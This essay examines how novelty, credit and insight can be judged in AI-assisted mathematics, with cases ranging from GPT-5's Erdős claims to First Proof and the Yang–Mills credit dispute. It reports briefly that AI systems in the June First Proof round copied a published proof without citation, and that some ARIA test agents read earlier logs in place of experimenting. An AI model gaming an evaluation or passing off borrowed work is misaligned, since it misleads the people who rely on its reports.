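Lean can verify a proof, and measurements can show that a fusion machine works, but neither can show whether someone else had the idea first. OpenAI ran into this problem in October 2025. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems by Paul Erdős that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, announced that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

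The list was on Thomas Bloom's website. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" there only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers, which made it useful for literature search, but it had not solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, these from an internal version of its model Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page collection with a Lean proof of each result. The main result concerns groups, which describe sets of symmetries. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate its structure. Every group anyone had examined since Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999 was sofic, but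 Astra constructed one that is not. It also disproved Alain Connes's 1980 conjecture that, for one class of groups, a related algebraic object uniquely identifies its group, by finding infinitely many groups that share the same object. Three of the other results answered Erdős problems. Bloom called the collection "big news" and rated it above the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

The August results were credibly new because specialists had been watching many of the problems for years. If someone had already found a non-sofic group, other group theorists would almost certainly have heard about it, whereas few people would notice the solution of an obscure problem. The Lean proofs don't explain why Bloom's two verdicts differed, because formal versions of the old proofs that GPT-5 found would also have passed Lean's checks.

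OpenAI says that the mathematical arguments came from Astra and that people turned its output into papers. SiliconANGLE reports a cost of about $2,000 for all ten solutions, while Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports up to $2,000 for each.

### Searching for an earlier solution

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had found a published solution earlier that month, but the company had not yet released its results.

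Barreto and Price soon had another solution, to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) claims only that no prior literature was found "as of the date of this writing". Failing to find an earlier solution makes it more likely that a result is new but doesn't prove it, because a later search could still show that the result is old.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues sorted Aletheia's 13 correct answers to Erdős problems by novelty. Two were new solutions, and two more were new solutions to part of a problem. In four cases Aletheia worked out an answer that people later found in print, and in five it pointed to a published solution. The team calls this count an upper bound on novelty, since there may be earlier solutions that nobody has found. Some of the known ones were in unlikely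 places. A passing remark in a 1981 paper settles Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known they had answered a question by Erdős. Problem 397 is almost identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

For the four rediscoveries, the team read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions. But the logs record only what the model looked up and wrote while working, and it may have absorbed a solution during training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those of people. Such a model could not have borrowed from later work, though it could still have taken an idea from an obscure earlier paper.

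Experts can catch what a search misses, because they may recognise an argument even when the notation and setting have changed. But even Bloom, who knows the Erdős problems better than almost anyone, had not known of the papers that GPT-5 found.

### Problems with sealed answers

Another approach is to use problems with unpublished solutions. For *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians chose ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less. Most of the questions were lemmas, small steps towards a larger theorem. The mathematicians published the questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until the end of 13 February. Anyone could try any AI system on them, with full access to the internet.

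A correct answer would not be new, since the organisers already had one, but the system would have had to work it out instead of finding it. However, Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a proof nearly identical to that of Problem 9 turned out to exist already. A sketch of the proof of Problem 1 was also on the website of Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, although the models the organisers tested could not fill in the gaps.

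| System, February 2026 | Problems judged correct | Who judged | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 (9 and 10) | The organisers | None, with one attempt at each |
| Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | 6 (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) | Experts whom the team consulted | Chose the better of two runs |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | At least 5 (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) | OpenAI, with feedback from experts | Suggested strategies to retry, asked for clarifications, chose among attempts |
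| System run by Cursor researchers | 1 (6) | Outside experts, according to Feng and colleagues | None reported |

Between them, Aletheia and OpenAI's model solved eight of the ten problems. Their scores are not strictly comparable, because the organisers set no formal grading scheme and the companies judged their own entries. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an earlier claim to have solved Problem 2. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the seven experts asked about Problem 8 considered the proof incomplete. The experts agreed on the mathematics but not on how much detail a proof needs.

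Choosing the best of several attempts also makes a large difference. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, an expert who can pick the best of ten independent attempts raises the chance of having a correct one from 10 to 65 per cent without contributing any mathematical idea. One of Aletheia's two runs solved four problems and the other solved five, and together they solved six.

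The organisers tightened the rules for a second round in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists, who graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. If proofs that needed at most minor revisions count as solutions, ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, each solved five, and Princeton's Momus, which had technical faults during its run, solved one. ProofCouncil and the Los Angeles system both used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model. They cost $3,186 and $4,799 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone.

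The referees also found borrowed ideas. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had published a proof of a closely related theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof, and some followed it line by line, even reusing the labels B, T, D and H. Two of the three did not cite the paper. The organisers write that a human author would have been flagged for plagiarism, but the answers still passed because the mathematics was correct. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil took a different route from the problem's authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Distinguishing the two kinds of solution required specialists.

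### Tracing an idea

Even when a result is new, the idea may have come from the person typing the prompts. Under First Proof's rules, a system could not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem. Without a full record of the prompts and responses, it is hard to judge whether a system met this requirement. Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose publishing a "human-AI interaction card" that lists who contributed what, in order, with a link to the full text. The card for Aletheia's First Proof entry has only two human contributions: the problem, pasted in unchanged, and a fixed instruction to check the solution and write it up. OpenAI's entry came with examples of prompts that "aim to simulate" what its researchers had typed, which is weaker evidence than a transcript.

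A transcript still needs interpretation. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. That wording contained no mathematics, but the model might not have succeeded without it. A prompt can also contain much of the solution without looking like a hint, for instance if it specifies the kind of counterexample to look for.

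Rerunning the model without the hints is a more direct test. Researchers can remove one hint at a time to see which one mattered. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs with both hints, seven without the first, and one without the second, the second hint probably carried an important idea. If removing either hint alone makes no difference, researchers should also remove both, because either one may be enough on its own. They need to cut off the model's internet access and use its original version, because a newer one may have learned the published answer in training.

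In a related test, Feng and colleagues took the prompts behind five papers to which Aletheia had contributed and gave them to Gemini Deep Think, another agent with the same underlying model. It reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of the papers. For one of these three, the original exchange had been too messy to repeat exactly, which shows how easily a record can become useless for this kind of test.

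### The stable forking counterexample

A 2026 result in model theory shows how mixed the origins of an idea can be. Model theory studies mathematical structures through the statements that are true of them. A theory is unstable if one of its formulas can order an infinite list, meaning that there are elements a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … for which the formula holds between aᵢ and bⱼ exactly when i is greater than j. For ordinary numbers, "x is greater than y" is such a formula. Stable theories have no such formula, and they have a well-behaved notion of independence that resembles that of vectors. Simple theories, a larger class, have a notion of independence with many of the same properties. In 1996 Bradd Hart, Byunghan Kim and Anand Pillay conjectured that whenever one thing depends on another in a simple theory, a formula without this ordering property accounts for the dependence.

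Freitag and Mutchnik (2026), in *A counterexample to the stable forking conjecture*, disprove the conjecture with a vector space whose scalars, the quantities that multiply vectors, do not all commute. The scalars are built from generators, one for each point of a random network with two sides. Two generators x and y satisfy xy = −yx if their points are on opposite sides and not linked, and xy = yx otherwise. The network contains every finite pattern of links between the two sides, including patterns in which the i-th point on one side is linked to the j-th on the other exactly when i is greater than j. The multiplication rules transfer this ordering to the dependence between vectors, so formulas without the ordering property cannot account for that dependence.

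Freitag and Mutchnik call this "an AI-generated result" and doubt that anyone would have found it soon without AI. But they had given GPT-5.6 Sol a detailed series of prompts, and told it to show that the theory is simple using a standard strategy based on a theorem by Kim and Pillay. They were also looking for an example of infinite rank (rank is a measure of complexity), because Mutchnik's earlier work had left little room for a finite-rank one. They say perhaps the key general idea is to let the formal language mention the generators but not all the scalars, and they trace their own version of it to a thesis by Kasal on a different kind of structure.

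Both the AI and the authors contributed to finding the counterexample and to proving that it works. The authors wrote the proofs in the paper and used AI only to proofread the text, but according to a note on funding, the arguments "were based on proofs generated" with Freitag's ChatGPT account. Rerunning the prompts without the mention of infinite rank, for example, would help to show how much that restriction mattered.

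### Autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues propose rating AI-assisted mathematics separately for autonomy and significance. A result may be primarily human, a collaboration, or essentially autonomous. Its significance ranges from Level 0 (negligible novelty) through Level 1 (minor novelty), Level 2 (publishable research) and Level 3 (major advance) to Level 4 (landmark breakthrough). They rate three of Aletheia's autonomous Erdős solutions at Level 0 and the fourth at Level 1, although the problems had been listed as open for decades.

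| Result | Autonomy | Significance | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's formula for eigenweights | Essentially autonomous | Level 2 | The rating is the team's own |
| Freitag and Mutchnik's counterexample | Collaboration | Probably Level 3 | How much the prompts contributed |
| Astra's non-sofic group | Essentially autonomous, by OpenAI's account | Level 3 or 4 | Outsiders have to rely on that account |

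Aletheia calculated eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, using techniques from another area that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question. The other two ratings use the same scale, and specialists might disagree with them. Landreman's field, one of the counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, is hard to place on the first axis because the paper doesn't describe the prompts.

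A result counts as "autonomous" here if the AI found the answer by itself, even if a person chose the question. The 0-to-5 scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* is stricter. Level 1 covers a single bounded task, and a system reaches Level 4 only if it formulates its own subsidiary questions and carries out a whole research programme within a broad area. The eigenweights calculation is in the most autonomous category of the first scale but would probably come near the bottom of this one. Anyone who calls a result "autonomous" in a headline should therefore specify which part of the research the AI did alone.

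### Disputes over credit

A record of prompts cannot settle a dispute with someone who was working on the same problem elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), on 1 September OpenAI began the work that led to its Navier–Stokes proof, and it announced the result a week later. The mathematician Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on an unpublished approach, and both had used OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said he did not know how the company had reconstructed the details so quickly.

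Scientific American reports that Buckmaster asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had seen his private prompts. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no but would not say whether the company had trained the model on users' data. OpenAI denied following directions derived from the work of Buckmaster and his collaborator. It later credited the two for concurrent work on a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes the offer as a sign that the complaint had some basis, but OpenAI might also have made it to rivals who had reached the result first independently.

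Buckmaster's best argument is that the timing was suspicious and only OpenAI can inspect the training data. In OpenAI's favour, separate groups sometimes reach the same result at nearly the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An outside audit of the training data and the model's logs could provide better evidence than either argument.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, by contrast, concerns published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but found, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI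 had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

The argument for the committee's complaint is that citations, besides rewarding people, show readers which parts of a proof are new and where the rest is explained. In OpenAI's defence, the missing credit does not weaken the proof, a revision can add it, and nobody who knew the earlier work had completed the argument. Both the committee and OpenAI can be right, because a new theorem can rest largely on old ideas.

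The Leiden Declaration had already warned about such conduct, accusing AI companies of "using published research without consent" and of threatening "the integrity of proof and attribution". Mathematicians also learn from published papers without asking permission, as a company might answer, but they are expected to cite what they use. The June round of First Proof showed that AI systems often do not.

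### Who should sign the paper?

Authorship practices differ. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. The original paper on the unit distance problem named only "OpenAI" as its author. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind side with the declaration. For papers based on work by the AI Aletheia, humans wrote the final versions and are the only authors, even where Aletheia supplied all the mathematics.

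Their reason is that an author answers for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, which Lean cannot check. If a reader finds a copied argument, someone has to explain or correct it, and a model cannot take on that duty. Not every human author can answer for a whole paper either. Price told Quanta Magazine that he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models, yet he is a co-author, with Terence Tao and others, of a paper on Erdős Problem 1196. His co-authors can answer for the proof.

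The case for crediting a company by name is that a large staff may have built and run the system without any one person having the mathematical idea. A company can also take responsibility, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three of its October manuscripts. But readers can't learn from the company's name alone who checked the argument or whom to ask about it.

Listing the model as an author shows readers where the ideas came from. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, says that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because he did not come up with the ideas. If such a paper lists only humans as authors, readers may credit them with ideas that were not theirs. But naming the model can obscure other contributions, such as those of the mathematicians whose work it learned from.

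Much of the disagreement arises because a list of authors has to show both who had the ideas and who is responsible for the paper. Freitag and Mutchnik separated the two by signing the paper themselves and beginning the abstract with "Using ChatGPT 5.6".

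## What would count as genuine insight by an AI?

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI models have ideas they can be credited with. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance disproof quotes Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, saying that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with the view of David Bessis, a former research mathematician, who thinks such successes rest on a mistaken picture of mathematics as the production of theorems. They disagree about both what the models did and what insight is.

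### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) quotes her 1998 definitions. Combinational creativity produces "novel (improbable) combinations of familiar ideas". Exploratory creativity is "the generation of novel ideas by the exploration of structured conceptual spaces", where a space is roughly everything that a set of rules allows. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. According to *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Boden wrote that it allows thoughts that were previously "literally inconceivable".

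Mathematics has examples of each. Descartes combined algebra with geometry by describing points with pairs of numbers. Someone who looks for a better arrangement of points in the plane is exploring. The mathematicians who gave −1 a square root changed the rules of arithmetic.

Boden's scheme counts AI output as creative unless it is old or worthless. AlphaEvolve qualifies because it explores a space of possibilities, and the unit distance disproof qualifies because it combines number theory with a problem in geometry. The scheme is less helpful for ranking results, because the ranking depends on how one defines the space. Landreman's stretched plasma field breaks the rules if the space contains only axisymmetric fields, but it is just another point in the space of all smooth fields.

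*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden's vocabulary makes it easy to describe AI as "sophisticated search" and then conclude that it is not really creative. That conclusion doesn't follow from the definitions, since exploring a space is one of Boden's three ways of being creative.

### Understanding as a test

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would use it, but they would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. To make this grasp testable, Krenn and colleagues borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who thinks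 of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

On this account, AI can play three roles. A computational microscope shows people what they cannot observe directly, as a turbulence simulation does. A resource of inspiration produces something surprising that people turn into a concept. An agent of understanding would do the generalising itself. Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists and found no example of an agent of understanding, but that was in 2022, before the current reasoning models.

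They say a machine understands a theory if it can either recognise the theory's consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or pass its understanding on to a human expert. In the test they propose, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions the teacher and student separately. They conclude that the teacher understands the theory if the referee cannot tell the quality of the two sets of explanations apart.

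These conditions exclude many useful discoveries. A program that found the best battery material ever made would not qualify unless chemists could apply the underlying principle elsewhere. Rediscovering a known law is also weak evidence, because the designers knew the answer and may have built part of it into their choice of data. Passing the test shows new understanding only if the idea is new, because a language model can learn from textbooks how to explain an established theory.

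### The Birch test

In 2023, researchers at a programme in Cambridge half-jokingly proposed a test named after Bryan Birch, who had used computer calculations in the 1960s to help formulate a famous conjecture. Yang-Hui He (2026) sets out its three requirements in *Calabi-Yau at 50*. A discovery must be automatic, meaning that the AI makes it without people steering. It must be interpretable, meaning that it is concrete enough to state as a conjecture. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that mathematicians find it hard and interesting enough to work on.

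A network that predicts a geometric quantity with high accuracy fails the second requirement if nobody can extract a mathematical statement from it. In 2021 DeepMind researchers used a network to find a new relation between properties of knots. Yang-Hui He judges that this result fails the non-triviality requirement because the researchers could prove it themselves, which is a strange reason to discount a discovery.

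The example that comes closest to qualifying involves elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, one can count the pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. For p = 5 there are 7 pairs, so p minus the count is −2. In work published in 2024, Yang-Hui He and three colleagues averaged these differences over many curves of the same rank, a measure of how many independent fractional solutions a curve has. The averages rise and fall in waves when plotted against the primes. The waves resemble a flock of starlings, so the researchers called the pattern murmurations. It meets the third requirement because number theorists are still working on it, but the example falls short because the researchers steered the search. *Murmurations* (2026) credits an "AI-human hybrid" and notes that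 Birch could have spotted the pattern in data available decades earlier.

According to Yang-Hui He, no major conjecture raised by an AI has passed the test so far. The results of summer 2026, including the unit distance disproof, look automatic, interpretable and far from trivial, but they answer questions that people had already asked, and the test was about raising new ones. A stricter version in *Mathematics* (2025) doesn't let people choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. Taken literally, this version would rule out most doctoral students as well as every AI, since people choose the algorithms that train AIs.

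Non-triviality is the hardest requirement to judge. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to measure it for machine-made conjectures about twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13). The method turns each conjecture into a list of numbers and calculates its distance from a cluster of known conjectures, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. A conjecture that opened up a new field might lie far from the cluster, but a nonsensical one might too. Das acknowledges that the judgement still depends on people.

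### The 1911 test

In February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test. He suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Hassabis would consider an AI that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein had very little data to suggest it, because Newton's theory worked extremely well. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, mentions only one known anomaly, a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that only fits patterns to plentiful data would therefore have had little to work with.

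Several groups have tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model trained on texts from before 1900. Its developer gave it observations that had puzzled physicists, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked about light knocking electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the suggestion, and it usually imitated the phrases of old physics texts. Another team used a 1930 cutoff for its training texts, but its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some texts were misdated and contained later knowledge.

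Passing the test would be impressive, but the 1911 cutoff gives the model a lot of help. Einstein had published the central idea, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907, so a model with that paper would be finishing a research programme that someone else had begun. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model restricted to old texts has much less to learn from than a modern one. The test is also so hard that nearly every human scientist would fail it.

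Testing models in invented worlds avoids some of these difficulties. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, places models in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must discover by experiment. Nobody can have published the rules, but they can still leak. When ARIA left old logs where agents could see them, some agents tried to read earlier attempts instead of experimenting.

### The sceptical argument

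A sceptic might deny that AI has insights at all, with an argument like this:

1. Insight requires grasp, which means seeing why something is so.
2. AI systems search through possibilities and recombine what people have written.
3. Their outputs are therefore not insights.

The conclusion follows only if searching and recombining can never amount to understanding. Most of the dispute is about this unstated premise, but the stated premises also need examining.

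The first premise is plausible if an insight is an event in someone's mind, but the word can also mean the idea itself. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each sum to 101, or 5,050 in total. This idea is an insight even when someone recites it without understanding it, though that person has not had the insight. So a model might understand nothing and still produce a proof that contains a new idea.

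Evidence suggests that a model can predict accurately without understanding what it predicts. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Mullainathan says that researchers know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well but need a way to test whether it has understood. The experiment supports scepticism about AI insight, but only for a model trained on orbits. A reasoning model that writes out an argument may behave differently.

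The second premise also describes much of human discovery. In the 1790s the teenage Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed a formula for roughly how many there are below any given number. Mathematicians didn't prove it until 1896. Gauss had found a pattern in data, and people still count that as insight.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes inventing a concept that unlocked a classical conjecture and felt like "a stroke of genius", then discovering that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. Bessis calls the stock of such unnoticed connections the Overhang and expects it to be enormous. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, while a model can train on nearly all of them. On this view, AI may achieve a great deal by connecting ideas that people already had.

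The unit distance disproof fits that description well. It uses infinite towers of number fields, which combinatorialists did not usually consider. Alon and colleagues point out that Hendrik Lenstra had used the same kind of towers to construct codes, and others had used them to pack spheres.

"Search" is a less satisfactory description, since no program that scores actual sets of points could have found the construction. The model's recorded reasoning includes the observation that the best arrangements may need number fields of enormous degree, and the suggestion that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Mathematicians often call it an insight when someone turns an obstacle into a method. Even if the process was still a search, it depended on good guidance, and a good sense of where to look is a large part of what people admire in mathematicians.

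Mullainathan considers the disproof a genuine conceptual advance, not simple brute force, because the model introduced some small new abstractions. But he thinks the disproof was still assembled from ideas in the literature, unlike Einstein's leap.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, strengthens the second premise by naming abduction as the ability that language models supposedly lack. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction finds the rule from many rainy days. Abduction starts from a wet street and proposes that it has rained. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces a new theory.

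The unit distance record seems to count against this claim, which Zahavy made four months earlier. The suggestion to look at number fields was a guess about where an explanation might lie, since it did not follow from anything the model had proved and no data pointed to it. But the guess stayed within existing mathematics, and Zahavy's main example is a new law of nature, so the claim may still hold for physics. Abduction can also lead to wrong answers, as it did when astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan, which does not exist.

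The other common reply to the sceptic is that only the product matters. A proof is valid whether or not its author understood it, and a drug can work without an insightful inventor. This reply is right about correctness but leaves open what the product of mathematics is. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work. If Thurston and Collas are right, judging AI by its product means asking whether it delivered an idea.

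Bessis adds a reason why people confuse the two. Proving a hard theorem used to require new concepts, so a proof was good evidence that someone had invented one. With AI, a proof is weaker evidence of that. Early in 2026 Bessis imagined a laboratory presenting a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that. The proof that arrived in November was more than eight times as long.

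### Five signs of insight

Nobody can observe grasp directly, in a model or in a person. But outsiders can look for signs of it.

An insight often shortens the solution to a problem. The pairing trick replaces 99 additions with one multiplication. Physics World reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in less than a page. Mathematicians had started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, but the model took another route. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. However, length depends on what a proof may cite. The unit distance proof takes only a few pages because number theorists had already built the towers it uses. Some great ideas also lead to very long proofs, and a blind search can find a short proof by chance.

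The idea should not have come from the user. By this standard, the models that helped Gómez-Serrano and colleagues disprove Grad's conjecture don't get credit for the main idea, because people had written the plan. But a model that receives no hints may still have taken the idea from its training data. Human researchers also get ideas from conversations and half-remembered papers, so requiring complete independence would disqualify most of them.

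A genuine insight should surprise experts. If specialists who have worked on a problem for years did not expect the approach, it probably wasn't obvious. But surprise depends on what the expert already knows, and someone who knew Lenstra's codes might have found the unit distance construction less surprising than a geometer did. Errors are often surprising too, as when the stellarator search produced a design with almost no predicted turbulence. Krenn and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who admitted that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do.

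A good idea usually transfers to other problems. Transfer is hard to fake because other people have to find the idea useful, but it is slow to appear and depends on what people choose to work on. After the unit distance disproof, Senger (2026) noted a surge of interest and published *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt to improve the bound that dates mostly from 2015 to 2021. This shows that the result attracted attention, but Senger was not using the AI's idea.

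Lastly, the system should be able to explain the idea when people question it. Language models can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they found the answer. Conversely, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas without being able to say clearly where they came from. Asking about altered cases is therefore more useful than asking for an explanation. For Landreman's field, an examiner could ask whether stretching it vertically instead of horizontally would also give an equilibrium. It would, because a vertical stretch only changes the size of the up-and-down swing, but the field would still be axisymmetric and so would not refute the conjecture. Anyone who understands the picture of the springs can answer without calculating, which is what de Regt and Dieks require.

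### Four cases

The table applies these signs to results described earlier. The plasma controller is the network that ran the magnets of the TCV tokamak.

| Sign | Stretched plasma field | Unit distance disproof | Typical AlphaEvolve improvement | Plasma controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the problem | Yes: force balance takes a few lines | Yes, given earlier work on number fields | No: a slightly better number | Saves engineering work, but doesn't simplify the physics |
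| Not supplied by the user | Unknown: Landreman did not publish the prompts | Apparently, by OpenAI's account | Partly: people set the score, the system wrote the program | Partly: nobody asked it to combine the coils |
| Surprised experts | Yes, mainly by its simplicity | Yes: most had believed the conjecture | Rarely | Somewhat: it departed from usual practice |
| Transfers | Yes, to further plasma fields | Some early signs within number theory | Sometimes, if the program captures a pattern | The training method does; the trained network is specific to TCV |
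| Can explain when questioned | No published test | Its reasoning states the idea; no published questioning | No: people must interpret the program | No: it only outputs voltages |

The unit distance disproof is the strongest candidate for an AI's own insight. The idea is identifiable, experts did not expect it, and the model's written reasoning shows how it developed. Alon and colleagues also point out a by-product, which is an early sign that the idea could be useful beyond this problem. In these towers of fields, the number of ways to write certain whole numbers as a sum of two squares grows exponentially with the degree.

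There is also evidence that the model's understanding was incomplete. Alon and colleagues call its use of many primes, where one is enough, "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The model also chose a more awkward kind of tower, apparently to avoid "nuisances" that turned out to matter little. But human mathematicians' first proofs are often clumsy too, and others simplify them later. A better test would be to ask the model which parts of its proof it could remove, without giving it access to the later papers.

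Landreman's field plainly contains an insight, and a later group reused the stretching argument, but it is unclear whether the stretching was the model's idea. The idea has the properties of shortening and transfer, but these do not show who came up with it.

The other two cases are weaker examples of insight. Most of AlphaEvolve's improvements are better answers in which no one has identified a new idea. The controller is what Krenn and colleagues call a resource of inspiration, because an engineer would still have to work out why its shared use of coils helps and apply that elsewhere.

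### A physical insight for comparison

A recent result in fusion theory shows what more would be needed. In 1982 physicists discovered that a tokamak plasma with enough heating suddenly becomes calmer and holds its heat much better, a state called high confinement. For decades they struggled to predict how much heating this takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), led by doctoral researcher Brenno De Lucca, has developed a theory.

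The team first reproduced the change in computer simulations, then wrote a mathematical model of what they saw. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from real tokamaks. Lee mentions no use of AI. In the theory, turbulence near the plasma's edge creates flows that suppress the turbulence, and the direction of the magnetic field affects how easily this happens. The theory also explains why the required heating first falls and then increases as the density rises.

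An invented formula shows why such an explanation is more valuable than a list of predictions. Suppose the required power in megawatts is 20/n + 5n, where n is the density in suitable units. The power is 25 at n = 1, 20 at n = 2, and 25 again at n = 4. Anyone who knows that one part of the required power falls with density while another rises can infer that there is a best density in between, and can predict which way it will move if either part changes. A neural network trained on the same measurements might give equally accurate values without explaining why there is a minimum.

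The theory predicts that reaching high confinement takes at least 43 megawatts in ITER, which plans to have 73, and 26 in SPARC, which expects to have 25. SPARC's two figures are so close that a small error in the theory could change whether it predicts high confinement there. No experiment on either machine has tested these figures, so applying the theory to them is still a prediction.

The theory would be just as insightful if an AI had found it. The AI would deserve credit only if it had identified the mechanism and answered questions about it, such as what would happen to the minimum if the flows formed more easily. The tokamak controllers and stellarator searches have not done anything comparable.

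### Should insight require new problems and theories?

Humans posed the question behind every result in the table, and some mathematicians think this is the main remaining difference between AI and human researchers. François Charton of the AI company AxiomMath, who is enthusiastic about AI in mathematics, told Physics World in May 2026, "Theory building is completely out of reach right now." Thomas Bloom said that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field that connects other branches of mathematics.

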